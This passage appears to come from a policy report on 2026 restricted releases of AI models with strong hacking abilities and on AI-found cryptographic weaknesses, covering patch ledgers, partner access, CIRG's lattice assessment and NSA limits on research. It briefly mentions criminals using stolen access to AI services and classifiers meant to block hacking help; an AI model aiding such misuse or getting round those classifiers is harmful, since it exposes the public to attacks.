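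The situation is probably better than the ledger indicates. Maintainers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some reports may turn out to be minor or duplicates. The ledger may also leave out flaws that Glasswing partners found and fixed in their own products. Repairs could speed up, since many partners now use Mythos to write patches, and Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to groups that patch open-source software or automate the work. Even so, the count would have to be very wrong for most of the reported flaws to have been fixed within the head start.

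Which flaws maintainers fix first matters, as well as how many they fix. Suppose attackers with an equivalent model would find one in five of the 5,083 flaws, or about 1,000. If maintainers had chosen their 217 fixes at random, they would have fixed around 43 of those 1,000. If they had fixed the flaws that attackers were most likely to find, all 217 could have been among the 1,000. A ledger that gave the severity of each fixed flaw and the number of people using the software would be a much better measure of the value of the head start than a count.

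The experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed that a patch can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new code to learn what was wrong. For organisations that are slow to update, the dangerous period may therefore begin when the patch comes out.

The exploit that Google attributed to AI in May and Anthropic's September report both show that attackers were using AI without waiting for Mythos. They don't show how many more attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because, as with GPT-2, there is no comparison case. But the argument for restriction is much stronger than it was for GPT-2, because outside tests confirmed the model's ability and criminals already had an obvious use for it.

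The restricted period seems to have done more for safeguards than for repairs. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and it released the model when it judged the classifiers strong enough, not when maintainers had caught up on repairs. Google set its schedule on the same basis. That is a reasonable use of the time if the classifiers keep blocking hacking requests, since an attacker who can't get hacking help from Fable 5 gains little from its release. But only the repairs made during the restricted period would still protect people against a future open model that comes without classifiers.

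### Who benefits, and who checks

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies influence which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm with Mythos can offer customers something that a rival without it can't. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American technology companies, some of which sell security products. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't fully assess those later choices. Naming them might have helped attackers choose targets, but Anthropic could have published its selection criteria and the number of applicants it turned down.

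The best reply is that large companies maintain software that nearly everyone uses, so a repair at Microsoft or in Linux also protects a small charity. But the charity still gets no help with its own website. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about 0.1% of that number. The verification programme and Claude Security should reach many more, but they arrived four to six months after the first partners got access.

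Critics of GPT-2 accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and Mythos Preview raised the same suspicion about Anthropic. *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (Urwin, 2026) asked whether the restriction was "extreme caution or ingenious marketing". It could easily be both. Calling a model too dangerous for the public makes it sound impressive, and Glasswing introduced it to some of the world's richest potential customers. But whatever Anthropic's motives were, the patched flaws and the outside tests are better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2.

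A more serious problem is that each company decided for itself whether to restrict its model. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it had no published rule for when it had to restrict Mythos Preview or when it could release Fable 5. Google has such a threshold but applies it itself. The government's intervention in June wasn't a good example of outside control either. It relied on a report that Anthropic said showed nothing special, and it ended about two weeks later. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing. Until such a body exists, outside testers such as AISI provide the most useful check, although they can't decide who gets access.

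Restricted models can also leak. Details of Mythos appeared online days before the launch, according to *Anthropic limits access to Mythos, its new cybersecurity AI model* (2026). That leak exposed only information about the model, which is much less serious than the theft of its weights or a partner's account. But every new partner adds employees whose passwords a criminal could steal, and one of the hackers in Anthropic's September report was already using stolen access to AI services. Google's rule that employers track use should help. The Claude Security arrangement is probably more reliable protection, because someone who steals that kind of account gets a scanner, not an unrestricted model.

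### Models that may never be released

By November the debate had moved from when to release such models to whether to release some of them at all. Axios reported that some staff doubted whether certain internal models could ever be released. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Anthropic's point is sound. Employees still use an internal model, possibly with fewer safeguards than customers would have, and anyone who stole its weights could run it with no safeguards. Withholding one company's model also doesn't stop competitors from building another. For hacking, though, keeping a model internal would prevent most misuse by customers, which was the main concern with Mythos Preview.

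A company could also keep the model private and share only its findings, as Anthropic did when it reported the first flaws it found to OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux. The company wouldn't have to vet thousands of users, but maintainers already have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with, and it would send them more without giving them a better tool for handling them. The company would also decide by itself whose software to check first.

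## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography: what was published and what was withheld

A company that keeps a model private still has to decide what to do with the model's findings. In 2026, models unavailable to the public found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography, rather than bugs in particular programs. Anthropic published two sets of these results, in July and November. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about other weaknesses, which they acknowledged in December but have not published. People often confused the November papers with the unpublished findings because news of both came out within a week.

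### What encryption and signatures rest on

Encryption keeps a message secret, and a digital signature shows who sent it and that nobody has altered it. A browser first checks a website's signature and then encrypts the traffic with a cipher such as AES, for which both sides hold the same secret key. Computers mostly use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography to sign messages and to agree on that key over an open network. These methods are safe only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Nobody has proved that no fast way exists. A large enough quantum computer would solve these problems, but nobody has built one. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the replacements as algorithms designed to withstand one. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures,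 rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so they routinely publish attacks. This makes their field much more open than research on dangerous viruses.

### July: HAWK and a shortened AES

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which announced two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, the model the company had restricted in April. One was on HAWK, a signature method competing to become an additional NIST standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model improved the best known attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical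 to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and short keys were much of its appeal.

The other attack was on a version of AES reduced to seven rounds. The full 128-bit cipher has ten, and researchers study shorter versions to see how much security margin it has. The new attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it still assumes that the attacker can get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, far more than anyone could collect.

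In June, Anthropic shared the HAWK attack with the method's designers, who included researchers at Leiden University. The university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) later described the episode as showing both the promise of AI and the difficulty of making security future-proof. Anthropic also showed advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and consulted academics. It then released both papers, code demonstrating the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES, and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time.

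Publishing the HAWK and AES attacks in full was easy to justify, because nobody used HAWK yet and the AES attack doesn't work on the full cipher. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green called the two results very different in quality, but neither put anyone's data at risk. Anthropic withheld the details of a third attack, on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher for small devices, because it hadn't finished checking them. Checking had become the slow part of the work. The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

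Anthropic ended the announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model broke something that people were using. It didn't have an answer yet, and thought academia, government and industry should work one out together.

### November: the lattice papers

On 16 November, Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers results about lattices. The recipients belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises researchers on disclosing such results and had 21 named members, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). The US government also saw the results early. Anthropic published them on 30 November, and the group released its own assessment the same day.

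The main result is a quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters for how security grows with size, but that at the sizes people use, it takes vastly more computation than older attacks. As an invented example, suppose the older attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a system of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³. At n = 256, the new attack is slower, taking 2⁵¹² steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, but at n = 65,536 it is faster, taking 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

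| Size of the system | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁵¹² steps |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁷²⁹ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 2,048 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹³³¹ |

The new attack is useless at the two smaller sizes but better at the larger ones, and making the system bigger no longer adds nearly as much protection. The real attack is similar and would also need a huge quantum computer. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened the case for a different, less efficient type of lattice.

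Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the papers don't break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods that rest on different mathematics. It also expected somebody to improve the attack soon. The papers slightly weakened confidence in lattice-based cryptography when governments wanted everybody to adopt it. People choosing a system for the next twenty years need to know that, which was a reason to publish the papers.

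The two weeks of private review worked fairly well, but rumours started before the review ended. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes how *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November and people then discovered the review group's new website, which promised a statement but didn't yet have one. Because the group was meant to handle emergencies, they took its existence as evidence that one was under way. Knodel concluded that it is sometimes responsible to wait before saying anything. A group that had existed for a year before its first case would probably have caused less alarm.

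### December: the weaknesses nobody has described

On 2 December, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Separately, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's secret networks, told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the call. A cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

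Specialist reporters Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, couldn't tell from the notices whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. They noticed that the agencies referred to several companies, and that the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to discover that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet is weaker than people thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before any AI model found them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, have nothing to do with the lattice papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

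The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and critical systems will finish sooner. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

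| | July | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models attacked | A candidate signature method and a shortened cipher | The mathematics behind new standards, using a quantum computer | Cryptography in wide use |
| Who knew first | HAWK's designers, academics, the US government, industry partners | Outside cryptographers, the US government | The US government, and later some other companies |
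| What the public got | Papers, code, the model's reasoning | Papers and an independent assessment | The existence of weaknesses, and advice to migrate |
| What the companies withheld | Details of results still being checked | No main result | Algorithms, methods, dates |

The findings were treated differently mainly because of who could be hurt. An attacker could do nothing with the July and November papers but might be able to use the December findings, though it isn't clear how much. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

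Outsiders can narrow down the missing dates a little. On 28 July, Anthropic described its attacks on HAWK and shortened AES as the strongest it had found so far. If that was accurate, Anthropic either found the withheld weaknesses later or hadn't yet understood how serious they were. VandeHei dates the private talks with the government to the summer, so the public may have waited about four months for a warning.

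### What the NSA reportedly asked for

The government's role became much more controversial once reporters learned that it might be limiting research as well as disclosure. Many of the reports rely on unnamed sources, and they disagree on some points. The main account of the proposed rules is a Reuters report of 6 December, which The Jerusalem Post carried the next day as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The cryptographer Grubbs (2026) collected other reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*.

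| Date | Outlet or company | Report or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information | OpenAI had paused work on potential cryptographic breakthroughs |
| 3 December | New York Times | OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request |
| 4 December | Financial Times | The NSA wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with it |
| 6 December | Axios | The government had asked the labs to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did |
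| 6 December | Reuters | Google had paused too, and the NSA was considering formal limits |
| 8 December | Anthropic | Customers may not use Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography |

According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google had almost stopped its own in November. The NSA was considering three rules: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a requirement that the agency see any significant finding first, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances are common for government contractors but have rarely applied to theoretical science.

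On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In Grubbs's summary, the NSA replied that it works with the labs to protect them from foreign spies and doesn't want to slow technological progress. Both the reply and the reports could be true, since an agency might ask for a pause in one line of research because it fears theft.

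Anthropic's new rule is better documented. CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* linked it to concern about AI's growing mathematical skill. Grubbs quotes the policy, which covers attacks on current algorithms, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols. It applies even to security professionals who have passed Anthropic's vetting, though customers may still look for bugs in cryptographic code. Anthropic expects the rule to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, or about one in 17,000. Most customers are therefore unlikely to be affected, but cryptographers could account for a large share of the blocked sessions. Anthropic concedes that it may block legitimate work on number theory and on designing new cryptography.

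### Slowing disclosure and slowing discovery

The government's case starts from the pace of progress. Nobody knows how soon the next finding will come, criminals and hostile states will get similar models, and some adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei. Theft is a more serious concern for a finding than for a model, because a mathematical idea may fit on a few pages or in one employee's memory, while a model's weights fill many disks.

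Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further two days later, suggesting, according to Grubbs, that some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should disclose threats to deployed systems responsibly, which can take time, but shouldn't slow discovery itself, because that wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same threats. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more spending on cryptography,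 but people without that interest have made similar arguments. Matt Blaze (2026) wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", because the field improves through inconvenient discoveries. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, warned that limits on finding flaws could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

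Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's point in their joint statement. This is hard to reconcile with the reports that both had paused at the NSA's request, and even harder with Anthropic's ban three days later.

Grubbs expects the limits to hurt defenders first. Engineers now have to find vulnerable systems, compare replacements and understand what a new attack means, and the best models could help with all of this. Large companies will probably negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and universities won't. Grubbs fears the NSA could eventually gain the control over academic cryptography that it has wanted at various times for half a century. The US government tried and failed to control strong encryption in the 1990s, and the 2018 report on malicious use warned AI policymakers against repeating that approach.

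A pause is easiest to defend for work that would turn the weaknesses already found into a complete break. Owners of vulnerable systems are already advised to migrate as fast as they can. A working attack would hardly change that advice, but it would be much more useful to a thief than the weaknesses alone. The case for pausing research on the post-quantum standards is much weaker. Everybody is about to depend on them, so the best time to find a flaw is now, before banks and hospitals have replaced their equipment. A rule that paused both kinds of research would protect the old systems for a while but leave the new ones somewhat less secure.

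### Who may speak, and what people guessed

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects more to who controls the explanation than to the withholding. NIST sets the civilian standards but issued only one statement, on 3 December. In it, NIST named no algorithms and apparently addressed only the published lattice papers, though it promised an earlier date for retiring the old methods. The NSA supplied the most useful technical information, but many cryptographers distrust the agency because its job includes reading other people's messages. As Soghoian understands it, academic experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them talk, and make NIST its public voice.

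CIRG assessed the lattice papers in public and didn't need anyone's permission to say how serious they were. As a compromise, the government and the companies could let a similar group read the December findings and publish a judgement of the danger, without the method. Readers would still have to trust the group, but it would have no interest in breaking codes or selling a model.

Without such a judgement, people worked from hints, several of which Soghoian collects. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the secret might be a way to attack common elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier said a source he considered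 reliable had reported that one of those curves was "broken", and added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought everybody was reading too much into the notices. On 7 December the New York Times identified elliptic curves as an area of concern, according to Grubbs.

None of this shows what the labs found. Cryptographers had disagreed about the outlook before the notices. Writing in October in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) was more optimistic than Green because he trusted the safety margins that designers build in. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

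The vagueness had drawbacks anyway. Reuters linked the announcement to a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptographic signatures. Soghoian worries about rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems out of service. If the guesses about elliptic curves are right, refusing to name them no longer hides much from a capable attacker, but if the guesses are wrong, some organisations may be replacing the wrong things first.

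### Applying the five factors

Shevlane and Dafoe's five factors, introduced with GPT-2, help to separate the case for hiding the method from the case for hiding everything else.

The first is what people would have without publication. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and Google was making progress too, so a rival with a comparable model could well find them. Chinese open-weight models trail the best public ones by months, though nobody has measured the gap in research mathematics, and the labs used unreleased models. A foreign intelligence agency may also have found the weaknesses years ago without any AI, in which case withholding them would not stop it from using them.

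The question of who could use the finding probably favours withholding the method for now. If a full attack still needs enormous computing power and further research, publishing the method would help a few states and almost no criminals. But those states are the most likely to have recorded years of encrypted traffic, and other researchers could use the paper to make the attack easier. Defenders gain much less from the method, because an engineer can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it.

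The warning seems to have increased the effort going into solutions. Google and Mozilla both moved faster towards newer encryption, according to Reuters, without waiting for a published attack. The companies that issued the warning got this benefit by disclosing only that weaknesses existed and what to do about them.

These weaknesses also have an effective solution, which synthetic text did not. The post-quantum standards don't share them, and organisations that distrust lattice-based cryptography can combine the standards with a second method.

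The difficulty is spreading the solution, as it was for the locksmiths and their master keys. Some software can update itself, but many machines have cryptography built into their hardware. The executive order that President Trump signed in June gives American agencies until 2030 to protect keys in their most important systems, until 2031 to protect signatures in those systems, and until 2035 to finish. The NSA suggests larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

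Keeping the method secret for months can't protect every system throughout a nine-year migration. It can protect the most important ones, such as browsers, large cloud services and the labs' own systems, until they have migrated, if their owners move as quickly as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to. The factors therefore support withholding the method for perhaps a year or two, but give much less support to withholding it with no end date. Coordinated disclosure normally includes a publication date, but the joint statement gives none. It also doesn't include a hash of the findings, like those Anthropic published in April for unfixed software flaws.

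### What would settle it

The most important missing fact is how much an attack would cost. If a government could already use the method to read ordinary web traffic for a few million dollars, the companies were plainly right to withhold it, and the delay in warning people looks much worse. If an attack would take decades on every computer in the world, the companies could have published the method as they did in July.

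It would be almost as useful to know when each company found a weakness, when it told the government, and when the government let others know. Those dates would show whether the people involved spent the period of silence preparing a fix or arguing about what to say. It would also help to know how many systems migrated in the meantime, and whether their owners would have chosen differently if they had known which algorithms were affected. Companies could publish much of this once the migration is further along, even if they kept the method secret.

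It is harder to find out whether anyone else already had the result. If the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the labs did, it had left Americans exposed to keep reading foreign messages, and its advice on secrecy deserves less trust. If it didn't know, its quick public warning counts in its favour. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. If China knew, withholding the method mainly kept it from people who might have helped measure the damage. The answers are in classified files held by the agencies with the least reason to publish them.
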